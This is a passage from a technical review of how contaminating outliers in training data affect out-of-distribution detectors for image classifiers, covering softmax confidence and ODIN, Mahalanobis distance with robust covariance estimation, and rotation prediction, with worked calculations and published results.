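| Mean of ten test sets | 0.908 | 0.986 | 0.986 |

Redrawing the labels lowered mean FPR95 from 30.2% to 5.2%. It helped even when 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels were wrong, raising mean AUROC from 0.546 to 0.967.

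These results support the idea that outliers with uninformative labels lower the network's confidence on unfamiliar images. They are much weaker evidence about an ordinary contaminated dataset, where the labels stay fixed and outliers rarely make up half of each batch. Wei and colleagues also trained with fixed random labels, but for those runs they reported accuracy and training loss, not OOD detection.

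### Why fixed labels lead to memorisation

In the formula, the network can only match the label shares at x on average. But in a finite training set, each photograph normally appears once, with one label, so a flexible enough network can reduce the loss to nearly zero by assigning a probability close to 1 to each training outlier's label. Predicting 10% for every class gives a loss of log 10 = 2.30 per outlier. With 2,500 outliers among 50,000 images, that adds 0.115 to the average training loss, which the network can remove only by memorising the outliers' labels.

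Gradients help explain why the network learns the shared pattern first. For an image with label y, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to logit k is p_k(x) − 1[k = y], where the bracket is 1 for the labelled class and 0 otherwise. If ten images of house numbers each have a different one of the ten labels, and the network gives every class a probability of 0.1, the ten derivatives for the "cat" logit are nine values of 0.1 and one of −0.9, which sum to zero. The features the ten images share therefore produce no net push towards any class. The details of each image still push the network towards that image's label, and the network later memorises those details.

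Researchers have observed the same order. *Instance Correction for Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (2021), which replaces some CIFAR-10 images with images of house numbers, relies on the finding that deep networks learn clean, easy patterns in the first epochs. Wei and colleagues write that networks easily memorise a finite set of outside images even if the labels are random. They also found that adding more outside images with fixed labels slowed the fitting of wrong labels elsewhere in the training set. They attribute this to limited capacity, since the same network needs more time to memorise more images. If they are right, a small number of randomly labelled outliers could do more damage per image than a large number, because the network can memorise them sooner.

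A network that has memorised its training outliers can still give a new house number either high or low confidence. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier that copies the label of the single closest training image gives a new house number a random class with an MSP of 1. Averaging the labels of the 100 closest images instead lowers the MSP to around 0.15 if all of them are randomly labelled house numbers. A network that has memorised its outliers may behave more like the single-neighbour classifier, which would restore the high confidence that the formula rules out. How far it does so depends on how it behaves between the memorised images, which we can't determine from the training loss.

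The network doesn't need to memorise outliers that share one label. If all ten house numbers are labelled "cat", the derivatives for the "cat" logit are all −0.9 at the start, and the network can learn the rule early. *LoD* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how readily this can happen. It gave an unlabelled mixture of ID images and outliers one extra label, K + 1, and trained a network on the mixture together with correctly labelled ID images. The loss on the outliers fell steadily and converged. The ID images in the mixture had higher and more erratic losses because their new label conflicted with the correct labels of similar images. The shared label was a new class rather than an existing one such as "cat", but house numbers labelled "cat" would have no such conflict either.

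Merging suitable outliers into known classes can even improve how a network learns those classes, an effect that *Unlocking the Power of Open Set* (2023) calls Class Expansion. Leopards labeled "cat" might plausibly have this effect. The same labels would hurt a detector that is supposed to flag leopards, and the classifier's improved accuracy would hide the harm.

### When to stop training

Since memorisation happens late in training, stopping early should preserve some of the low confidence that random labels produce. *Unleashing Mask* (2023) found that a network detects OOD images better at a middle stage of training than at the end, and attributed the later decline to memorisation of atypical samples. Those samples came from ordinary training data rather than a deliberately contaminated set, so applying the result here is an extrapolation, but a plausible one, because a mislabelled house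 number in CIFAR-10 is also highly atypical.

Knowing when to stop is harder. At the middle stage in *Unleashing Mask*, the network had not yet reached its best accuracy on ID images, and returning to that stage improved detection at some cost in accuracy. An engineer who keeps the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy would therefore tend to stop too late. (Accuracy and OOD detection often rise together across different networks, but that correlation need not hold within one training run.)

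Closed-set noise is easier to notice from test accuracy than open-set outliers are. When Wei and colleagues used ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, test accuracy fell after the learning rate dropped at epoch 140, as the network fitted the wrong labels. Open-set outliers may not cause such a fall, since the network can memorise them while accuracy stays high. If the outliers share one label, early stopping helps little, because the network learns the harmful rule along with the genuine classes.

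### Detection after training on a contaminated set

The closest measurements with outliers left in the training set are in the supplement to *Beyond Clean Training Data*. Li, Kang and Kim mixed a small share of images from an OOD dataset into an ID training set, gave them random ID labels while preparing the data, and tested detection on the same OOD dataset. One of their detectors was Generalized ODIN, a relative of ODIN that builds temperature scaling into training. Its AUROC fell in every pair of datasets:

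| ID training set | Outliers in training and test | Clean | 1% outliers | Share of the margin over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | EMNIST letters | 1.00 | 0.814 | 37% |
| MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST clothing | 1.00 | 0.802 | 40% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA faces | 0.67 | 0.591 | 46% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 0.620 | 0.569 | 43% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet | 0.614 | 0.533 | 71% |
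| ImageNet-1k | iNaturalist | 0.653 | 0.604 | 32% |
| ImageNet-1k | OpenImage-O | 0.584 | 0.545 | 46% |

The last column compares each loss with the distance between the clean AUROC and 0.5. At 2% outliers, the CIFAR-10 AUROC fell further, to 0.572. The AUROC for the letters was identical at 1% and 2%, as were the AUROCs for both repaired versions of the detector. This looks like a copying error.

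Taken at face value, the results contradict the idealised formula, which implies that training outliers make detection easier when their labels are random and the test outliers are of the same kind. Memorisation would explain the reversal, since 1% of the 45,000 CIFAR-10 images used for training is only about 450 outliers, few enough for a network to learn one by one.

Memorised labels may not be the whole explanation. On Fashion-MNIST, four other detectors fell from 1.00 to between 0.806 and 0.813, almost the same drop, although they use networks that learn to reconstruct images and never use the labels, so something common to all five must have contributed. The perfect clean score on letters is also hard to believe, because a handwritten "O" can look exactly like a zero. On natural images, the detector started with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.67, well below what larger networks achieve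 with plain MSP on similar tasks. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used a classifier with only three convolutional layers, to match the size of the networks behind the other detectors.

Random variation between runs is a less likely explanation, because over ten repetitions with two of the other detectors, the standard error in AUROC was at most about 0.003, far below the losses in the table. The direction of the effect is therefore credible, at least for these networks, but its size may differ in a modern classifier. Researchers could measure how much of the damage comes from memorisation by training one large network with fixed random labels and another with redrawn labels, then comparing them on the same new outliers after each epoch.

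### Outliers of a different kind

The formula offers little guidance when a network trained on house numbers is given a photograph of a kitchen. Both p(x) and q(x) may be tiny for that image, and their ratio is then of little practical use because no training images lie nearby. The network has to extrapolate, as it does after clean training.

With redrawn random labels, the benefit extends to other outliers. Wei and colleagues' outside collection excluded images from the scene classes in Places and LSUN, yet AUROC rose from 0.874 to 0.975 on Places365 scenes and from 0.957 to 0.996 on Gaussian noise, which resembles no photograph. But their collection was large and varied. A few hundred house numbers would push a network far less towards low confidence on unfamiliar images in general, and it might learn only to recognise house numbers.

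CIFAR-100 remained the hardest test set, with an FPR95 of 23.5% even after this training. Its images are closer to the ID classes, so the network has to make a finer distinction. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that results could differ for real outliers, which may resemble the class whose label they carry. Their experiments excluded this case by assigning labels at random. A wolf labelled "dog" might make foxes look more like dogs to the network, but a house number labelled "dog" probably would not. *Beyond Clean Training Data* doesn't help answer this question, because the training and test outliers came from the same source in each pair.

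### What ODIN can recover

None of these studies measured the original ODIN after training on outliers with ID labels, so its behaviour has to be worked out from its formula. The ten detectors in the supplement to *Beyond Clean Training Data* include neither ODIN nor plain MSP. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 models and varied data augmentation, self-supervised and adversarial training, and training schedules, but not contamination.

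Temperature scaling can help when the network has memorised outliers only in part. At a high temperature, ODIN ranks images by the average gap between the top logit and the others. Suppose the network first learns to give house numbers ten equal logits, and memorisation then raises one of them:

| Image | Ten logits | MSP | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | 7, 5.5, then eight at 0 | 0.813 | 6.4 |
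| House number, not memorised | ten at 0 | 0.100 | 0 |
| House number, partly memorised | 4, then nine at 0 | 0.858 | 4.0 |
| House number, fully memorised | 8, then nine at 0 | 0.997 | 8.0 |

MSP ranks the partly memorised house number as more familiar than the dog, and a high temperature reverses that order. Once the house number's top logit reaches 8, temperature scaling no longer helps. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that temperature scaling relies on some remaining difference in the lower logits.

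A shared label can remove that difference. If a house number and a real cat have the same logits, they have the same score at every temperature. The target probabilities can even give the outlier a higher score. In the worked example, if the small ID part is spread evenly over the ten classes, the gap in log-probability between "cat" and each other class is log(0.983 / 0.00186) ≈ 6.3. If q/p is 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the gap grows to about 13.2. The more typical the house number is of the training outliers, the more strongly ODIN would score it as in-distribution, if the network comes close to the target.

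ODIN's input perturbation adds information about how quickly the score changes around an image, so it could separate two images with identical logits. It works on clean data because ID images tend to have larger gradients than OOD images with the same score, but this may not hold when the training data contain outliers.

In the earlier example, the step raised an ID image's score from 0.80 to about 0.90. The OOD image also started at 0.80, with a gradient sum of 50. Suppose memorisation leaves the network with sharp boundaries between neighbouring house numbers, and this gradient sum rises to 120. The OOD image's score after the step would be 0.80 × exp(0.0012 × 120) ≈ 0.92, which is higher than the ID image's, so the perturbation would make detection worse. If the network has instead learned to give all classes nearly equal probabilities on house numbers, the gradient there should be small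 and the perturbation harmless, but MSP would already separate house numbers from ID images well.

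## What do training outliers do to Mahalanobis distance?

Training outliers change what the network learns and also distort the class means and covariance matrix that the Mahalanobis detector computes from the network's features. The size of this distortion can be found with a short calculation.

### How outliers distort the mean and covariance

Take the training images that carry one class label, and hold the feature network fixed. Suppose a fraction 1 − ε of them are ID images, whose features have mean μ and covariance Σ. The rest are outliers with mean μ + δ and covariance S. The average over all of them is

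(1 − ε)μ + ε(μ + δ) = μ + εδ,

so the fitted mean moves towards the outliers. Each group contributes its own spread to the fitted covariance, plus the offset of its centre from the new mean. That offset is −εδ for the ID images and (1 − ε)δ for the outliers, which together add

(1 − ε)ε²δδᵀ + ε(1 − ε)²δδᵀ = ε(1 − ε)δδᵀ.

The fitted covariance is therefore

(1 − ε)Σ + εS + ε(1 − ε)δδᵀ.

The last term stretches the covariance towards the outliers, so Mahalanobis distance shrinks most in the direction where they lie.

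Suppose that, along one direction, inliers and outliers both have variance 1, their means are δ = 8 apart, and outliers make up a fraction ε = 0.1 of the training data. A fit to the inliers alone gives the outliers' mean a squared distance of 64. Including the outliers moves the fitted mean from 0 to 0.8 and raises the variance from 1 to 1 + 0.09 × 64 = 6.76, so the squared distance falls to (8 − 0.8)²/6.76 ≈ 7.7.

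Outliers that lie farther away hardly stand out more. The general expression for their squared distance is (1 − ε)²δ² / (1 + ε(1 − ε)δ²), which can't exceed (1 − ε)/ε however large δ is. At ε = 0.1 the limit is 9. The distance is limited because the fit always makes the average squared distance of the training points equal to 1 in every direction, so a tenth of the points can't average more than 10.

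### Why this matters in 512 dimensions

The stretched variance makes outliers harder to detect because the detector adds up squared distances over all its features. With only one feature, dividing every squared distance by 6.76 would leave the ranking unchanged. If 512 features follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared distance of an ID image averages 512, with a standard deviation of √(2 × 512) = 32. When the detector is fitted to clean data, new outliers with δ = 8 average 576, which is two standard deviations higher. When it is fitted to contaminated data, the gap shrinks from 64 to 7.6, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

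Treating the sums as roughly normal gives an AUROC for each combination of errors at ε = 0.1:

| Fitted mean | Fitted covariance | Average gap between outliers and ID images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 64.0 | 0.91 |
| Shifted | Correct | 51.2 | 0.86 |
| Correct | Stretched | 9.5 | 0.58 |
| Shifted | Stretched | 7.6 | 0.57 |

The covariance does nearly all the damage, and it takes few outliers to do it:

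| Contamination rate | Squared distance at the outliers' mean | Limit for very distant outliers | AUROC in 512 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | None | 0.91 |
| 1% | 38.4 | 99 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 14.3 | 19 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 7.7 | 9 | 0.57 |
| 24% | 2.9 | 3.2 | 0.52 |

The last rate is the one that Albert and colleagues found in their WebVision samples.

The normal approximation closely matches a published simulation. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) simulated outliers that also lay 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean in one direction, but among 1,024 dimensions. With clean training data, the detector's AUROC was 0.831, and the approximation gives 0.834. Many uninformative dimensions can therefore obscure a clear signal even without contamination.

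### Scattered outliers and learned features

The calculation assumes that the outliers form one cluster. If the same 10% formed ten equal clusters in ten perpendicular directions, the effect in each direction would be about the same as that of a single cluster at a 1% rate, and the squared distance at each cluster's mean would be about 38 instead of 7.7. Outliers scattered evenly around the class mean would inflate every variance equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

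The damage is also confined to one direction. Suppose the training outliers are house numbers, and the test set includes photographs of kitchens whose features are offset by 8 in a direction perpendicular to that of the house numbers. The kitchens' squared distance stays at 64. If their offset were at 45° to that of the house numbers, the squared distance would fall to about 35.

The assumption of a fixed network is harder to defend, because the network has trained on the outliers too. If they are all labelled "cat", the network can learn to give house numbers the features of cats. That shrinks δ, and better estimates of the mean or covariance can't then separate house numbers from cats. With fixed random labels, a network that memorises the outliers may move each one towards its labelled class. The outliers would then distort the class means less, since they would no longer lie far from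 them. New house numbers might also land near those means, or somewhere else.

The assumption holds if the features come from a network that was trained on other data and left unchanged, but detection can then be worse. Ren and colleagues used a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. Mahalanobis AUROC was 0.672 with the pre-trained features and 0.944 after further training on CIFAR-100. AUROC also varies with the choice of network. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) reports values from 0.817 to 0.962 on the same pair of datasets for five pre-trained networks after further training on CIFAR-100.

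### Class means and the shared covariance

The detector computes a mean for each class but one covariance for all classes, so the effect of outliers depends on how their labels are distributed. Suppose a training set of 50,000 images has 4,500 genuine images in each of ten classes and 5,000 images of house numbers. The house numbers lie 8 units from every class mean, in a direction in which the classes don't differ.

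With random labels, each class receives about 500 house numbers. Every class mean shifts by 0.8 and the shared variance rises to 6.76, as in the first example. If all the house numbers are labelled "cat", they make up 53% of that class, and the cat mean moves 4.2 units, more than halfway towards them. The shared variance rises only to 4.03, because a single class contributes the excess. In this direction, the centre of the house numbers is then closer to the cat mean (squared distance 3.6) than the centre of the real cats is (4.4). The other nine classes keep their correct means but share the stretched covariance.

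A separate covariance for each class would confine the damage to cats, but each matrix would be estimated from only a tenth of the data. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, showed the effect of sample size with clean simulated data. In 2,000 dimensions, with two classes and a shared covariance, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of about 0.5 when trained on 1,000 points per class. With 10,000 per class, it came close to a method based on local density, which exceeded 0.8 at either size. More data removes this sampling error but, at a fixed contamination rate, not the error that outliers cause.

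On real features, neither choice of covariance was clearly better. Maciejewski and colleagues trained a 101-layer ResNet, which has 2,048 final features, on clean CIFAR-10:

| Distance to the nearest class mean | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, shared covariance | 0.911 | 0.782 |
| Mahalanobis, covariance per class | 0.893 | 0.859 |
| Euclidean | 0.930 | 0.874 |

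Euclidean distance uses no covariance, so outliers can harm it only by shifting the means. This is an advantage when the training set is contaminated, but Euclidean distance doesn't always work well on clean data. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it scored only 0.752 on images of house numbers, while Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance scored 0.818.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

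Ren and colleagues proposed a way to stop uninformative dimensions from drowning the signal. They fit one more Gaussian to all the training images together, ignoring the labels, and subtract the squared distance to it:

RMD_k(x) = MD_k(x) − MD_0(x).

MD_k is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class k, and MD_0 is the squared distance under the label-free fit. The OOD score is the smallest RMD_k over the classes, and a high score indicates an OOD input. In a direction where the classes don't differ, the two fits are almost identical, so their contributions to RMD_k cancel.

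This subtraction raised the AUROC in the 1,024-dimensional simulation from 0.831 to 1. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, AUROC rose from 0.749 to 0.810, slightly above MSP's 0.801. For the Vision Transformer after its further training, the subtraction lowered AUROC from 0.944 to 0.931.

Ren and colleagues tested the score only on clean training sets, but its formula shows what contamination would do. Outliers that differ from the ID images only in a direction shared by all classes cancel out along with the noise, whether the training set is clean or not. For outliers in a direction that separates the classes, the labels decide. In the simulation, the two class means lie at −4 and 4 standard deviations, and the outliers at −12 and 12. Adding such outliers to the training set changes the average scores as follows:

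| Training set | Average score of ID points | Average score of new outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0 | 56.5 |
| 10% outliers, each with the nearest class's label | −0.3 | 3.0 |
| 10% outliers, random labels | −0.5 | −0.6 |

Most of the separation remains when the training outliers have the nearest class's label, because the noise from the other 1,023 dimensions is gone and a gap of 3.3 is still large. The separation disappears when their labels are random. The idealised calculation for softmax confidence gave the opposite result.

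### The minimum covariance determinant

Statisticians have long known that outliers can distort a fit enough to escape detection, an effect called masking. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) illustrates it with 13 chemical measurements from each of 59 Italian wines. Ordinary Mahalanobis distances flagged none of the wines, while distances from a robust fit made seven stand out.

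The robust fit came from the minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator, which searches n points for the h points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures how much volume the points fill, so these are the most tightly packed h points. The estimator computes the mean and covariance from that subset and multiplies the covariance by a constant to make up for the trimming. In the one-direction example, the tightest half of the data contains no outliers, and the squared distance at the outliers' mean recovers from 7.7 to about 51.

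The usual guarantee for such an estimator is its breakdown value, the smallest fraction of points that someone would have to replace with arbitrary values to make the estimate useless. A single sufficiently distant point can ruin an ordinary mean or covariance. For p features in general position, the breakdown value of the MCD is

min(n − h + 1, h − p)/n.

The breakdown value is largest when h is about (n + p + 1)/2, and it approaches 50% as n grows. According to *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008), no estimator that adapts consistently when the features are rotated, shifted or rescaled can exceed this limit.

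This protection weakens as the number of features grows. With 5,000 images per class, the highest possible breakdown value is about 45% for 512 features but only 30% for 2,048. The estimator can't handle 512 features in CIFAR-100, which has 500 images per class, because the covariance matrix of every subset has a determinant of zero. A regularised version avoids this by mixing the covariance with a fixed matrix.

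Discarding data also makes the estimate noisier. Hubert and colleagues report that on clean Gaussian data with ten variables, variances estimated from half of the points are only 20.5% as efficient as the ordinary estimates, so the same precision takes about five times as much data. A second pass, which restores every point close enough to the robust fit, raises the efficiency to 82%.

Finding the best subset exactly would mean trying every one, so practical algorithms repeat a "concentration step". They fit a mean and covariance to the current subset, compute every point's distance, and keep the h closest points as the next subset. The covariance determinant never increases, but the process can stop at a subset that isn't the best. The standard algorithm therefore starts many times from p + 1 random points to improve the chance that at least one start contains no outliers. If 10% of the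 training points are outliers, a random start contains none 73% of the time with two features, but the chance falls to about 3 in 10²⁴ with 512 features.

Even starting from a subset without outliers wouldn't be enough in 512 dimensions. Suppose 10% of a class of 5,000 images form a cluster at δ = 8 with the same spread as the ID images. Under the contaminated fit, their total distances exceed those of ID images by only a quarter of a standard deviation. By a rough calculation that ignores sampling error, 8.5% of the 2,756 closest images would still be outliers. Further steps reduce this to about 8%. A start without outliers ends at the same figure, because trimming images that are unusual in the other 511 directions reduces the determinant more than excluding the cluster does. AUROC would improve only from 0.57 to 0.58. This is consistent with the breakdown value, which only guarantees that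 outliers can't push the estimate arbitrarily far.

Widely scattered outliers are much easier to remove. If their variance is 1.5 times that of the ID images in every direction, their squared distances under a fit to ID images alone average at least 768. That is at least eight standard deviations above the ID average, so the concentration steps would discard nearly all of them.

Maciejewski and colleagues fitted the MCD and the ordinary covariance to 5,000 clean simulated points. New points from the same distribution lay farther from the fit than the training points did, and the difference grew with the number of dimensions. It was larger for the MCD, even with more than five points per dimension, the usual rule of thumb. They conclude that the MCD is unsuitable for high-dimensional data.

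### The robust generative classifier

*Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2019) applies the minimum covariance determinant (MCD) estimator to the features of image classifiers. The method replaces a trained network's softmax layer and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. For each class, it starts from a random subset of slightly more than half the images and takes two concentration steps. It then pools the class covariances into one and classifies new images by Bayes' rule, treating each class as a Gaussian. The full version combines the class probabilities from several layers.

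They prove that the fitted means and covariance approach the correct values as the dataset grows, while the ordinary averages keep the errors derived above. The proof assumes that the outliers are more widely scattered than the ID images and that the kept subset is small enough to exclude them all. It also treats every candidate subset as a random draw from the two groups, so it doesn't account for the way trimming keeps a compact cluster in the fit.

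For their open-set experiments, Lee, Yun and colleagues replaced 60% of the CIFAR-10 training images with outside images, kept the old labels, and trained a 100-layer DenseNet:

| Source of the outliers | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 79.01% | 83.37% |
| ImageNet | 86.88% | 87.05% |
| Both | 81.58% | 84.35% |

The theorem can't explain these gains. Each class had about 2,000 genuine images left, but the method kept more than 2,500, so at least a fifth of those must have been outliers. Some of the improvement may come from combining layers. In a test with 40% closed-set noise, switching from ordinary averages to the MCD raised a ResNet's accuracy only from 65.92% to 68.03%, and combining layers raised it to 75.28%.

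These figures also measure accuracy, not OOD detection. They show that a Gaussian fitted to contaminated features can be useful, but not that the MCD restores the Mahalanobis detector's performance.

### Later corrections to the covariance

Recent work has mostly tried to improve the distance without identifying outliers. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) reports that the length of the feature vectors interferes with the score, and normalises every vector to length 1 before fitting. No outlier can then lie more than 2 units from an ID image. This limit gives only partial protection, because the damage depends on δ relative to the spread of the ID images, and normalising can shrink that spread too.

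Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, start from the problem of outlying training features that distort the covariance. For each test image, their method reduces the covariance in the direction of that image's own features, which increases its distance. To protect what the network has learned about the classes, it does this only in directions where the training features vary little. These are their average AUROCs over six OOD datasets:

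| Detector on a DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original Mahalanobis distance | 0.859 | 0.776 |
| Mahalanobis baseline with normalised features | 0.952 | 0.895 |
| Full method | 0.968 | 0.924 |

The baseline with normalised features already achieved most of the gain. The results come from ordinary training sets with no added outliers, so they don't show that the method corrects for contamination. The method might not address the problem in the worked example, because the cluster raises the variance in its direction from 1 to 6.76, which could put that direction among the high-variance ones that the method doesn't change.

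Any method that relies on the majority of a class also fails when the outliers are the majority. If 10% of the training images are house numbers and all of them are labeled "cat", they make up 53% of that class, which is above the MCD's breakdown value. The MCD could then keep the house numbers and discard the cats. Even in a class without outliers, trimming removes unusual ID images. If 5% of the cats are hairless and all of them fall outside the kept subset, the detector becomes more likely to flag hairless cats as OOD.

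## What do training outliers do to rotation prediction?

Rotation prediction uses no class labels, so outliers can't introduce wrong ones. When the training procedure rotates a house number by 90°, it correctly labels the result "90°". But the detector depends on the network failing on outliers, and nothing in training makes it fail on house numbers. With enough capacity and training time, the network can learn to orient the outliers as well as the ID images.

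### Correct labels for unwanted images

As with class labels, one can calculate the probabilities that training aims at. Suppose the network sees an image x after one of four equally likely turns. The only clue to the turn is how common each orientation is in the training set, so the target probability of the correct answer is

p_train(x) / Σ_r p_train(R_r(x)),

where the sum runs over all four orientations of x. For a house number, the ID density is close to zero in every orientation, which leaves εq(x) / Σ_r εq(R_r(x)). The contamination rate cancels. If 97% of house numbers like x are upright in the training set, the target is 0.97 and the rotation loss is 0.03, whether ε is 0.1 or 0.001.

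A network that reached these targets would rank images by how consistently their kind appears the right way up:

| Orientation in the training set | Best probability for the correct rotation | Rotation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Upright in 97% of cases | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Upright, but identical after a half-turn | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Equally common in all four orientations | 0.25 | 1.39 |

If the ID images are airplanes photographed at every angle and the outliers are upright house numbers, the airplanes have the higher loss and AUROC falls below 0.5. Outliers with no preferred orientation would still have a high loss, no matter how many the training set contains.

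Rotation labels follow a rule, so the network doesn't have to memorise the outliers one by one, as it does when their class labels are random. What it learns from the house numbers in the training data also applies to new house numbers.

When rotation prediction shares a network with a classifier, the outliers' class labels matter again. Suppose the combined score is L_rot(x) − KL(U ‖ p), and ID images and house numbers both have a rotation loss of 0.11. A dog with a class probability of 0.9, and the rest spread evenly over nine classes, scores 0.11 − 1.76 = −1.65. If random labels have made the class probabilities of house numbers uniform, a house number scores 0.11 and the detector still catches it. If all the training house numbers were labelled "cat", as in the earlier example, a house number scores about −3.25, so the detector ranks it as less likely to be an outlier than the dog.

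### Inlier priority

Training takes time to reach these targets, and the network may fit the ID images first. *Unleashing the Potential of Unsupervised Deep Outlier Detection through Automated Training Stopping* (2023) splits the average loss into two parts, which in the notation used here are

L = (1 − ε)L_in + εL_out.

The gradient splits in the same way. At ε = 0.1, it is 0.9 times the average gradient of the ID images plus 0.1 times the average gradient of the outliers. If the two averages have the same magnitude, the ID contribution is nine times as large.

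*Effective End-to-end Unsupervised Outlier Detection via Inlier Priority of Discriminative Network* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "inlier priority" for the resulting tendency of a network to reduce the loss on ID images first, even though training treats all images alike. The paper derives the ratio for a small network with one hidden layer and random initial weights. The expected squared length of each group's summed gradient is roughly proportional to the square of the number of images in the group, because squaring a sum of N gradients produces N² pairs, each contributing about the same amount in an untrained network. At ε = 0.1, the squared lengths differ by a factor of 81 and the lengths by a factor of nine.

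This result is less informative than it looks. In the reviews NeurIPS published with the paper, one reviewer called the conclusion trivial because the larger group obviously dominates the gradient of an untrained network, and the area chair agreed. The calculation also doesn't cover later training steps, when the network has begun to treat the two groups differently.

The direction of the gradient probably matters more. For each image, Wang, Zeng and colleagues measured how far the gradient of the whole batch points in the direction that would reduce that image's own loss fastest. They called this the "de facto update". A simplified version treats each group as a single gradient of length 1, with c as the cosine of the angle between them. At ε = 0.1 the push on the ID images is 0.9 + 0.1c, and the push on the outliers is 0.9c + 0.1:

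| Cosine c | Push on ID images | Push on outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| −0.2 | 0.88 | −0.08 |

When the gradients from outliers and ID images point the same way, the network improves as fast on outliers as on ID images, even though ID images outnumber them nine to one. But training on ID images makes the network worse at predicting the rotation of outliers if the two gradients point in slightly opposed directions. *GradStop* (2024) analyses inlier priority using the same two quantities, the ratio of the gradients' lengths and the angle between them. *What Drives the Inlier-Memorization Effect?* (2026) also uses early training dynamics to develop a theory of outlier detection.

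Wang, Zeng and colleagues measured almost the same average push on ID images and on outliers at first, but the push on ID images then became larger. The gap seems to have been modest. For CIFAR-10 horses, the plotted averages lie roughly between 0.0008 and 0.0009, so most of what helped the network with horses also helped it with the outliers.

### When outliers are numerous, alike or easy to orient

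At the 24% contamination rate that Albert and colleagues found in WebVision, ID images outnumber outliers by about 3.2 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 at ε = 0.1. The ID images' share of the gradient also shrinks as training goes on. Suppose the network eventually gives the correct rotation a probability of 0.98 for ID images and 0.50 for outliers. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the correct logit are then 0.02 and 0.50 in magnitude. Weighted by the groups' shares of the data at ε = 0.1, they are 0.018 and 0.050, so the outliers contribute almost three times as much as the ID images.

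The same NeurIPS reviewer had predicted something like this, arguing that once each ID image's gradient becomes very small, a large enough network fits the outliers too. Wang, Zeng and colleagues found that the ID images' total gradient stayed larger than the outliers', but their plots cover only the first few hundred steps.

Inlier priority also depends on the ID images acting as one group, which they may not. If learning to orient trucks does little to help the network orient cats, the 5,000 house numbers in the earlier CIFAR-10 example have the advantage, because each class has only 4,500 genuine images.

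Some outliers are easy to orient even when the training data contain no outliers. Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-Class Classification*, trained networks on faces without glasses and treated faces with glasses as OOD. Scoring by the rotation output gave an AUROC of 0.514, barely better than chance, because glasses don't make a face harder to orient. They also found that when the task was to tell cats from dogs, the rotation output sometimes relied on a human face in the background, so an outlier with a person in it could be mistaken for an inlier.

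### Experiments on contaminated image sets

To test detection without any labels, Wang, Zeng and colleagues took one class of a dataset as ID and mixed in images from the other classes. Their network had to recognise which transformation they had applied to an image. The transformations included rotations, flips, shifts and rearranged patches, so the results concern a broader task than rotation prediction. The main score was the entropy of the predicted probabilities, with high entropy indicating an OOD image.

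The extended version of the work, *E3Outlier* (2022), reports these AUROCs at contamination rates of 10% and 20%, averaged over the choice of ID class:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, 10% / 20% | SVHN, 10% / 20% | CIFAR-100, 10% / 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.558 / 0.547 | 0.512 / 0.507 | 0.552 / 0.544 |
| Transformation network's features with isolation forest | 0.640 / 0.602 | 0.734 / 0.692 | 0.556 / 0.543 |
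| Transformation network's own output | 0.835 / 0.793 | 0.860 / 0.810 | 0.792 / 0.770 |
| Contrastive learning with transformation prediction | 0.890 / 0.836 | 0.901 / 0.848 | 0.841 / 0.829 |

Doubling the share of outliers in the training data from 10% to 20% lowered the transformation network's AUROC by between 0.022 and 0.050. The experiments didn't include training data without outliers, so they don't show how much the first 10% reduced AUROC.

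The scores are for the training images themselves, including the outliers. In a letter to the journal's reviewers, Wang, Zeng and colleagues say this makes the result less obvious than in ordinary OOD detection, where the network can be expected to be uncertain about outliers because it never trained on any. Here the network trained on both inliers and outliers, so they attribute its remaining uncertainty about the outliers to inlier priority.

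The weak autoencoder results complicate that explanation. An autoencoder's loss gives ID images the same nine-to-one weight, as the NeurIPS area chair pointed out, yet its AUROC was close to chance on all three datasets. The area chair also objected that the autoencoders were much smaller than the transformation network. Size can't fully explain the weak results, because a large ResNet pre-trained on ImageNet, combined with an isolation forest, reached only 0.648 on CIFAR-10 at the 10% rate. The reviewer who had criticised the derivation came to think the task itself explains the difference. Every image in transformation prediction has the same few possible answers, so ID images can reinforce one another, while an autoencoder has to produce a different output for each image.

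The experiments are close to a best case for inlier priority, because the inliers form one large, fairly uniform group while the outliers are split among nine small ones. With 6,000 ID images of one CIFAR-10 class, a 10% contamination rate means about 667 outliers, or roughly 74 from each of the other nine classes. The advantage could be much smaller in a classifier's training set, which has several ID classes and may contain many near-identical outliers added by a web search.

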